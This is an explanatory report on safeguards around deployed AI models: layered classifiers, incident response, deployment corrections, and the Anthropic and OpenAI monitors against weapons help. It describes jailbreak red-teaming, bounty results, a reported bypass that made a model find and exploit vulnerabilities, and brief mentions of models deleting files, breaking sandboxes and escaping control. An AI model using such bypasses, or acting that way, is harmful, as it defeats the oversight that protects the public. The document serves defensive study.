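# Safety engineering in production AI systems: monitoring, incident response and safety tooling at AI companies

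## Background: safeguards around a deployed model and how incidents are handled

Safety engineering in production AI systems is the work of keeping an AI model from causing harm while people are using it. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, train their models to refuse dangerous requests. But users find jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give help that its training taught it to refuse, and models sometimes behave in ways that nobody saw in testing. The companies therefore add safeguards, which are measures outside a model's core training that prevent, detect or limit harm from its use or behaviour. Filters that block answers are safeguards, and so are rules about who may open an account. An incident occurs when a model or its safeguards cause harm, or come close enough to require a response.

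The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most capable models, sorts protective measures into five classes. Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, for instance by filtering its training data. Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep to acceptable goals when it works on its own. Detection and intervention covers automated checks on a model's inputs and outputs, and the responses they trigger. Access control determines who may use a model and what the model itself may access, for example by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to stop its actions from affecting other systems. Supporting-ecosystem measures help outsiders defend themselves, for example through shared warnings about new threats.

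Capability limitation and behavioural alignment happen mostly during training, and the Forum does not expect them to be enough on their own, which is why safeguards are layered. A user can paste knowledge that was filtered out of the training data back into the conversation. Someone who fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on new examples, can sometimes undo its refusals with a few dozen harmful examples.

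### One request, from sign-up to review

Suppose a user asks Claude for a program that steals saved passwords. Before the user can type anything, Anthropic tries to block fraudulent accounts at creation. Each message reaches the model preceded by a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The message is also checked by a classifier, a model or model component that labels text, images or actions, in this case as harmful or harmless. If the message gets through, Claude may still refuse, since its training covers attempts to produce malicious code. If Claude starts to answer, an output classifier can check the words as they appear and cut the answer short.

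Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes these classifiers as Claude models with special prompts or fine-tuning. Several run at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation so that Claude responds more cautiously, for example to a user who seems to want spam or malware. Anthropic calls this response steering. The company stops Claude from answering at all only in a narrow set of cases.

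The safeguards described so far run while the user waits for a reply. Slower ones look for misuse that seems harmless one message at a time. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization, in which software summarizes single interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble across an account. Some misuse, such as a network of fake political commentators, may be visible only in the combined summaries. Anthropic's threat intelligence staff also look beyond single flagged messages to investigate who is misusing the system and how. Anthropic may then warn the user or close the account.

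| Step | When | Who handles it at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account checks | At sign-up and during use | Safeguards team |
| System prompt | Before each reply | The operator; Safeguards can add instructions |
| Input classifier | Real time | Safeguards team |
| The model's own refusal | Real time, learned in training | Fine-tuning teams, with advice from Safeguards |
| Output classifier | Real time, as the reply forms | Safeguards team |
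| Review of stored conversations | Afterwards | Safeguards, including threat intelligence |
| Warning or account closure | Usually afterwards | Safeguards, enforcement staff |

The Safeguards team in the table includes people from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. It writes the Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude, and asks outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety to look for weak points in it. The team also tests new models before release. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it concluded that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Before launch, the team built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspect accounts. When its detectors find a recurring fault in Claude's answers, the team can report it to the fine-tuning staff, who may adjust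 the reward models that score answers during training.

Detectors differ in setup effort, speed and running cost. According to the Frontier Model Forum, prompting a general language model to judge whether a text is harmful takes little effort to set up, but each input adds cost and delay. A custom-trained classifier takes longer to build but is faster and cheaper to run. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that works on the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Probes are cheaper still, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model version. Human reviewers currently handle ambiguous cases best, but they are slow, and using them means a stranger reads somebody's conversation.

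Anthropic still relies heavily on simple matching to detect known child sexual abuse material. It compares uploaded images with databases of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of that material. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unseen images produced 2,018.

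Later review also requires someone to keep the conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, argues that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it is not enough. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model. Banks, hospitals and other regulated customers objected, so the company designed an alternative. The records stay in the customer's own cloud storage, automated systems analyse a rolling window of them, and flags go to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. This solves a privacy problem but may leave Anthropic knowing less about which of its flags were right. The company promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready, which by its own reasoning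 leaves slow, scattered misuse hard to catch.

### Why one detector is not enough

Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. If *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

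precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

A detector's precision depends on how rare the harm is, and dangerous requests are very rare. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 100 million conversations are dangerous. A detector with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate screens all the conversations, and a second check with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate then screens those the detector flagged.

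| | Dangerous | Harmless | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | about 100,000 | about 0.1% |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 86 | about 1,000 | about 8% |

About 999 of every 1,000 conversations the detector flags are harmless, even though it looks excellent on paper. A reviewer spending five minutes on each flagged conversation would need more than 8,000 hours to read them all, but only about 90 hours to read those left after the second check. The second check can also use a large and expensive model, because it runs on only a thousandth of the traffic. This is why staged systems put a cheap check with high recall first, a slower and more discriminating one second, and human reviewers last.

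However, staging lowers overall recall from 95% to about 86%, because whatever the detector misses never reaches the second check, which misses some more. The calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If a small classifier wrongly flags a harmless question about toxicology, a larger one may well do the same, in which case more than 1,000 harmless conversations would still be flagged after the second check.

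The precision a company needs depends on what it does with a flag. Withholding one answer by mistake annoys a user. Closing accounts automatically at 8% precision would shut out nearly twelve innocent people for each guilty one, assuming one conversation per person, and a mistaken report to the police would be worse. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes responses that escalate with the severity of the threat, from modifying the answer to human review and, in severe cases, contacting law enforcement.

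Companies seldom publish the precision of their enforcement, but appeal outcomes give a rough indication of it. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. In the same months of the previous year, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), it banned 690,000 accounts, less than a sixteenth as many, and reversed about 1,000 bans out of 35,000 appeals, or close to 3%. Neither percentage measures the error rate across all bans, because most banned users never appeal, Anthropic judges the appeals itself, and the grounds for a ban that it lists in 2026 include breaches of its terms of service and use from unsupported regions as well as harmful use.

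### The incident response cycle

Detectors and reviewers handle routine abuse, but an incident requires a plan agreed in advance. AI developers have borrowed their plans largely from computer security. A 2012 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes incident response as a cycle. An organisation prepares by writing plans and deciding who may shut down what. When something goes wrong, it detects and analyses the problem, contains the damage, removes the cause and restores normal service. It then uses what it learned to prepare for the next incident.

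Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced that guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They explain that incidents were fairly rare in 2012 and responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so an organisation that waits until the end to draw lessons learns them too late. The new version has six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover), and lessons from any of them can change the others at any time.

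NIST's definition of an incident fits AI imperfectly because it centres on threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information systems, along with breaches of security and use policies. It suits a stolen password better than a chatbot that gives a distressed person bad advice while every server runs normally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, separate from the company's plan for cybersecurity incidents. Warnings may come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, and staff then decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is.

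An incident's severity level determines how quickly people respond and how senior the responders are. A company might page one engineer for a fault that affects a few users, but alert its executives to one that could kill people. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to write down the severity criteria in advance, along with which roles are authorised to disconnect a system. Many organisations also keep playbooks, which list the steps to take in a particular kind of emergency.

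Staff also take turns on call, so that an automated alert can page someone at any hour. *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, describes Google's approach. Alerts should reflect what users experience instead of the internal state of the machines, and each one should call for some action. In a large incident, an incident commander coordinates the response, and a communications lead answers questions and sends out updates so that an operations lead can concentrate on fixing the problem. Google adapted this scheme from one that US emergency services use for wildfires and earthquakes. Alerting is probably the difficult part for a language model, because a model that has started to flatter its users still replies promptly and returns no error code.

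Anthropic's Safeguards team has its own on-call rota for enforcement. A 2026 job notice, *Incident Response Manager, Enforcement*, describes a manager who would run the rotations, keep the written instructions current, handle referrals to the police and NCMEC, and manage urgent cases that also involve the policy, legal, product and communications departments. A job notice is better evidence of what a company wants than of how well its incident response works, but this one does describe a small team covering a growing area and a response toolkit that still needs to mature.

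Once service is back to normal, the team writes a post-mortem, which gives the incident's timeline, causes and fixes. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists common triggers for writing one, including data loss, a monitoring failure, and a rollback, the replacement of a faulty version with an earlier one. Google's post-mortems are blameless, which means their writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The reason, which Google traces to medicine and aviation, is that people who expect punishment hide problems, and a company cannot fix problems it doesn't know about. Google gives the example of an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. He rolled it back at once, and his colleagues applauded him and gave him two bonuses.

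### What a developer can change after release

Containment is the step that differs most from ordinary computer security, because a developer can restrict a model in many ways short of switching it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave an early systematic account of these options. It argued that testing before release will never find every danger, because tests are immature, some harms appear only when a model interacts with other systems, and people keep finding ways to get more out of a released model. It concluded that developers should be able to restrict a released model quickly, in whole or in part.

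| Kind of correction | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| User-based restrictions | Block an account or a group; admit only approved users |
| Access frequency limits | Cap the prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs; shorten the text a model can take in; switch off fine-tuning; limit autonomous action |
| Use case restrictions | Forbid high-stakes applications; cut off web browsing and other tools |
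| Shutdown | Withdraw the model; power down its servers; delete it; bar its return until an independent review |

One of their hypothetical cases shows how the tools work together. A company raises the number of prompts customers may send each hour, which suddenly makes software agents built on its model practical. Journalists then discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers that people depend on for their safety, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit months later, after finding the culprits and adding new controls.

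O'Brien and colleagues expected that shutting down a model would become harder over time. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had come to rely on either. Withdrawing a model that thousands of products depend on breaks those products and may send customers to a competitor, so O'Brien and colleagues urge developers to agree possible restrictions with customers in advance and to arrange fallbacks. They also suggest that a security operations centre, a team that typically monitors a company's systems around the clock, would be well placed to do this work. These measures don't help with open-weight models, because developers can't restrict a model once they have released its files for anyone to download and run.

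AI companies were slow at first to adopt incident response plans. A 2024 article in Tech Policy Press found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear and detailed plans for incidents after release. A year later, an outside rating, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave Anthropic 50% for its escalation procedures because its policy promised to develop procedures but described few existing ones.

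Policy documents may understate what companies were already doing. By 2025 Anthropic manually vetted the users it exempted from certain classifiers, paid outsiders for threat intelligence and had prepared several rapid responses to jailbreaks. Account bans, output filters and the switch that disables computer use for a single account all fit into the 2023 table. OpenAI's 2026 framework adds standing response teams, a search for root causes and a retrospective where needed, but its public text gives no severity scale and does not name the corrections those teams may apply. Shared playbooks are still scarce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists them as future work and proposes that they cover steps such as revoking access, freezing fine-tuning and rolling back to a known safe version.

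### Misuse, misbehaviour and use inside the company

A correction works only if it matches the source of the harm, which can be misuse, where a person wants something harmful and the model helps, or misbehaviour, where the model does something harmful that nobody asked for. Blocking an account stops a fraudster, but it does not fix a model that deletes a customer's files while trying to finish a task, because the next customer gets the same model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides the work in the same way, into safeguards, which are meant to prevent dangerous use of its models, and alignment, which is meant to ensure that the models do not cause harm on their own. Classifiers, probes and stored logs can serve both purposes.

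Planning for AI misbehaviour is the newer field. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) covers cases where people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system. It describes the research as being at an early stage, with most of the directly relevant work dating from the preceding year. The proposals it surveys nonetheless fit the four phases of NIST's 2012 guide.

Safeguards can also depend on whether a model is deployed externally, to customers, or internally, to the developer's own staff. Internal use often begins before release and sometimes has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models it releases generally carry classifiers that block prohibited hacking in real time, while outside testers and some early partners receive versions with reduced safeguards so that they can measure what a model can do. For its employees'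 AI agents, the company has relied heavily on offline monitoring, which detects problems after they occur.

Safeguards designed for customers can miss other users. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The corrections of 2023 can also be applied to a company's internal use of its models. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a new model after a series of incidents and rebuilt the safety system around it, with monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone.

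## Anthropic's classifiers against requests for help with weapons

Anthropic runs dedicated classifiers to stop Claude from helping anyone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Their main target is the universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field. Someone who has one can keep getting answers, whereas an ordinary jailbreak may fail on the next question. Anthropic reasons in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that a person without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon. The classifiers are therefore meant to make universal jailbreaks hard to find, and other measures are meant to block them quickly once found.

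### How the classifiers are made

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that starts with a constitution, a written list of what Claude may and may not produce. The list permits recipes for mustard, for example, but forbids recipes for mustard gas. With Claude's help, Anthropic's researchers turn the list into many invented prompts and answers that cover every class of content. They translate these examples into other languages and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. They then train the classifiers on the results, adding a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor so that the classifiers do not learn to block everything that mentions a chemical.

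The original system used one classifier to check the user's input and another to score Claude's answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The output classifier could stop an answer midway. If it had checked only finished answers, the system would have had to hold back every reply until it was complete or let users read harmful text before it was checked.

Anthropic generates the classifiers' training examples from a written list, so it doesn't need to collect real conversations about topics such as nerve agents. It can change what the classifiers block by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining.

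### The tests of February 2025

Anthropic first invited 405 red-teamers to test a prototype, and 183 took an active part. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all of them. None succeeded, despite spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power to be practical.

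The researchers then built a lighter version and ran an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was not statistically significant, and the system used 23.7% more compute. The strong result against human attackers came from the earlier, heavier version.

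For a week in February 2025, Anthropic also let the public attack a version of the system meant to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants who got past at least one question, and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and the company paid the four a total of $55,000.

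Anthropic estimates that all four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Their answers usually contained less detail than an unguarded model would have given. This is weak evidence that the classifiers limited them, because contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed. The challenge was easier than a real attack because contestants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, which a weapon-maker could learn only by trying the instructions, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

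### Judging the question and the answer together

Further testing showed that the two-classifier design could miss answers that look harmless unless read alongside the question, because the output classifier never saw the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then evaluates the answer in that context as the model writes it. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities in the new design about half as often per attempt, but it cost 50% more to run because a larger model now had to check every answer.

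To bring the cost down, the researchers put a cheap check in front of the expensive one. In the final version the cheap check is a linear probe, which reuses activations that Claude computes anyway while it writes. For each token the probe calculates a score

*z* = *w* · *a* + *b*,

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* a list of learned weights and *b* a constant. A higher score means that the exchange looks more harmful. The calculation is so small that it costs almost nothing. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, the researchers estimate that a probe across all layers takes about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

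The probe was hard to train because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to detect harm before the exchange is over. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous, standard training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token by the probability of harm the probe assigns at that point, so the harmless opening has almost no effect on training, while a confident false alarm has a large effect. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one high-scoring token would not end a reply.

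When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model. The system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone, because they tend to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers have more misses in common, and the arithmetic of staged detection doesn't account for this overlap. OpenAI's biology monitor also has two stages, but the one that uses less compute screens for the topic rather than jailbreaks.

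The researchers ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic through December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score conversations without affecting them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Red-teamers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing it. The table compares the four designs. In it, a serious hole is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

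| Design | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | Serious holes found | Refusals on real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

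The clearest gain is in compute, with the final system using less than a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier and just over a thirtieth as much as the original pair. Some of that saving comes from newer base models and better engineering, since updating the larger classifier alone cut its compute to a third. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of February 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older pair had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

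### Deployment, bounties and rapid response

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4, released that May, was the first model to carry these classifiers as part of a stricter set of protections. Anthropic's policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that it could not rule it out and chose to be cautious.

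Before release, the classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 test cases that combined 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks. Anthropic expected people to break the classifiers eventually, so it also set up a bounty programme, which initially offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on quality. The top reward comes to $520 an hour for 50 hours of skilled work, and the company planned to watch black markets for signs that a jailbreak was worth more than that. Cunningham and colleagues later raised the maximum to $35,000. Anthropic also uses the programme to check whether its slower monitoring detects people who get past the classifiers.

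Once someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic can ask a language model to write many variations of it and retrain the classifiers on them. It tested this on about 16,000 red-team prompts split by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Producing a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but putting it into service could take days. A jailbreak that exploits a basic flaw in the design could take weeks or months to fix. The company predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. Even if that prediction is right, a patient attacker could still get answers on some days.

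### The nuclear classifier

The people who know which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous can't share much of what they know. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for a year in a secure environment, then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and the company turned it into a classifier. Anthropic could not share users' conversations with the NNSA, so both sides checked the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts.

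The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that almost three quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and finding no false positives among those 80 is compatible with an underlying false positive rate of nearly 4%. That rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic, where nuclear weapons requests are very rare.

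Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news. Hierarchical summarization, which had more context, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. The company judged that the classifier worked well on real traffic but gave no detection or false positive rate for that traffic.

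### One model, two levels of access

By 2026, the classifiers had to cover hacking as well as weapons. On 9 June that year, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a rival model). That day it also released the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, initially to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When a classifier fires on Fable, an older and less capable model (initially Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead, and the system notifies the user.

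Anthropic's outside bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours testing Fable 5's hacking safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one during brief initial testing. In another outside test, Fable 5 did not comply with any of a set of harmful hacking requests, even when testers used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

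Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities, with a working demonstration of how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

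The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier was blocking the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had shown in 2025 that it could retrain a classifier in under an hour, but this speed was of limited use while the company and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

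Anthropic's draft scale grades a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw when it was made public in December 2021 would have scored high, but it would score 0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw. On that reasoning, the Amazon finding was minor, though Anthropic, the scale's main author, was also the company whose model had been suspended.

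Access became more formal with the release of version 5.2 in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations to apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. Business customers outside these programmes can use Mythos indirectly, through a product that scans their own code for flaws. A thief who steals an approved customer's access key also gets the looser safeguards. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys and monitors how approved customers use the models.

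### The complaint about blocked work

Fable 5's classifiers angered many people who wanted to use it. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, AI researchers objected as soon as they learned that the system would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and security. People who defend computer systems have a similar complaint. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had trouble using models with safeguards while responding to an intrusion in July 2026.

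At launch, Anthropic put the share of Fable sessions with any rerouting at under 5%. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology, however, so this average doesn't show how often biologists were affected. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, which means the rate for biologists was close to 100%. Similarly, in 2025 the classifiers refused few ordinary queries but wrongly flagged 17.9% of a set of graduate-level biology questions. Quick fixes can increase these false positives. Retraining against new jailbreaks raised that 17.9% to 21.5%, and the classifier introduced in response to the Amazon report also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

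Anthropic replies that it blocked harmless requests on purpose. It sets the classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably innocent, so that a jailbreak that shifts the boundary slightly still does not reach anything dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It argues that the alternative was to delay the release of the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. It also argues that harmless and dangerous requests are hard to separate in biology. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research into snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from.

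The company has since narrowed the blocks several times. In August it rewrote the biology constitution to spell out exemptions for harmless uses, retrained the classifier, and measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the model was allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. For Fable 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that blocks fell by about another 55% overall, including about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before.

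These figures support the claim that Fable now blocks much less than it did in June. They do not give the share of harmless requests that it still blocks, because they are relative reductions and some of them count all blocks, including correct ones. They also combine blocks made in error, such as flagging a patient who asks about a lab result, with blocks required by policy. A better classifier can remove only the errors. After the August update, Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which left it unusable for professional drug development, according to Anthropic. Greater accuracy will not help a virologist whose questions the classifier is supposed to block. Her only remedy is the verification programme, which takes into account who is asking as well as what they ask.

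### What red-teaming hours can establish

Anthropic's case for the classifiers depends heavily on hours of red-teaming, but hours without a universal jailbreak are weaker evidence than they may seem. If such jailbreaks turn up at random at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a rate of about one every 330 hours. Results from 2025 fit this pattern. Invited testers found none in 3,000 hours, and the public then found one in 3,700 hours, although the questions and the classifiers differed.

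Small counts also make it hard to rank the designs. If the final system of 2026 were as weak as the original pair, red-teamers would have found between three and four serious holes on average in 198,000 attempts, but they found one. A system that weak would do this well by luck about 12% of the time, so the final system is probably stronger, but the test is not conclusive.

The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on who is looking. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the 2026 design that used a small classifier and then a larger one, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The hours spent in a bounty programme therefore show how much effort a jailbreak takes for people like its participants. A state weapons programme has better people and more time, and the effort needed should also fall for everyone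 as AI systems get better at searching for jailbreaks. Anthropic warned in 2025 that attackers would adapt to classifiers once they became common, and that answers to some questions are easier to extract than others.

Red-teaming is more convincing when it finds a vulnerability. The developer can then train on that case and estimate roughly how long the next one will take to find. But red-teamers can only attack the system they have access to. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks even when the classifier was sound, and they recommend testing the whole path from the user's message to the reply. For almost a year, Anthropic's contractors sent messages through a path that had no bioweapon classifier, and attacks on the public version of Claude could not have revealed that.

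## OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor and the safety models it released

OpenAI uses two stages to screen its models' answers for help with biological weapons. A fast classifier first checks whether the text concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before giving a verdict, compares the text with a detailed policy and can block it.

The design dates from July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. As a precaution, OpenAI rated the agent "High" in biology, the level at which its rules require extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

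### From a question to a ban

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card sorts biological content mainly into three classes. Weaponization covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading checks on synthetic DNA orders. High-risk dual-use biology covers help that would let someone design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even if the goal is a vaccine. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations. OpenAI trains the model to refuse weaponization requests and to give no detailed, actionable help with dual-use work, and it uses the monitor for cases where that training fails.

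If a user asks why a virus culture keeps dying, the topic classifier flags the exchange as biology and escalates it to the reasoning model, which classifies the answer. A general account of cell culture would reach the user, but detailed troubleshooting for a dangerous pathogen would not. The system scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

Account enforcement is slower. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, look for users who are trying to create a biological threat and ban them. OpenAI also watches for banned people who return under new accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. It tested this process on two days of traffic from its own red-teamers. Every active red-teamer ended up in the high-risk queue, and staff banned them all. This result is encouraging, but red-teamers ask many dangerous questions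 in a short time, and a user who spread them out would stand out less.

OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month and also sold it to other businesses through its API, which lets their software call the model. This made it harder to trace misuse to one person, because OpenAI can see which business sent a request but not which of that business's customers typed it. The *GPT-5* system card introduces a safety identifier, a label that a business can attach to each end user so that OpenAI can ban one person without cutting off the whole application.

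### How much the two stages catch together

OpenAI published test results for each stage.

| Stage | What it has to separate | Test set | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic classifier | Biology from everything else | Prompts and answers resembling ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization and high-risk dual-use content from other biology | Jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, and borderline cases, with labels from biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

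The monitor blocks dangerous content only if the first stage escalates it and the second stage recognises it. If the two stages make unrelated mistakes, then

combined recall = 0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80,

so about one dangerous item in five gets through. The independence assumption matters little here, because the first stage misses so few items. If the second stage would also have missed everything that the first stage missed, combined recall would be 83.8%. If their misses never overlapped, it would be 79.8%.

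The test sets are a bigger source of doubt. The 96% is for recognising biology in general, most of which is presumably homework and health questions. An attacker who disguises a question as fiction or computer code may get past the classifier more often. The 83.8% comes from a deliberately difficult test set, so the reasoning monitor probably does better on ordinary dangerous requests. The 80% is best read as a rough figure for hard cases.

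Although the monitor's recall may also seem low for a safeguard against mass casualties, OpenAI argues that a would-be attacker has to keep asking for weeks or months, which gives the monitor many chances to flag them. At 80% recall, someone who needed ten forbidden answers would have about one chance in 10 million of getting them all without a flag, if the misses were independent. But a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once will probably do so again, in which case the attacker is almost as likely to get all ten answers as to get the first. This is why OpenAI, like Anthropic, concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

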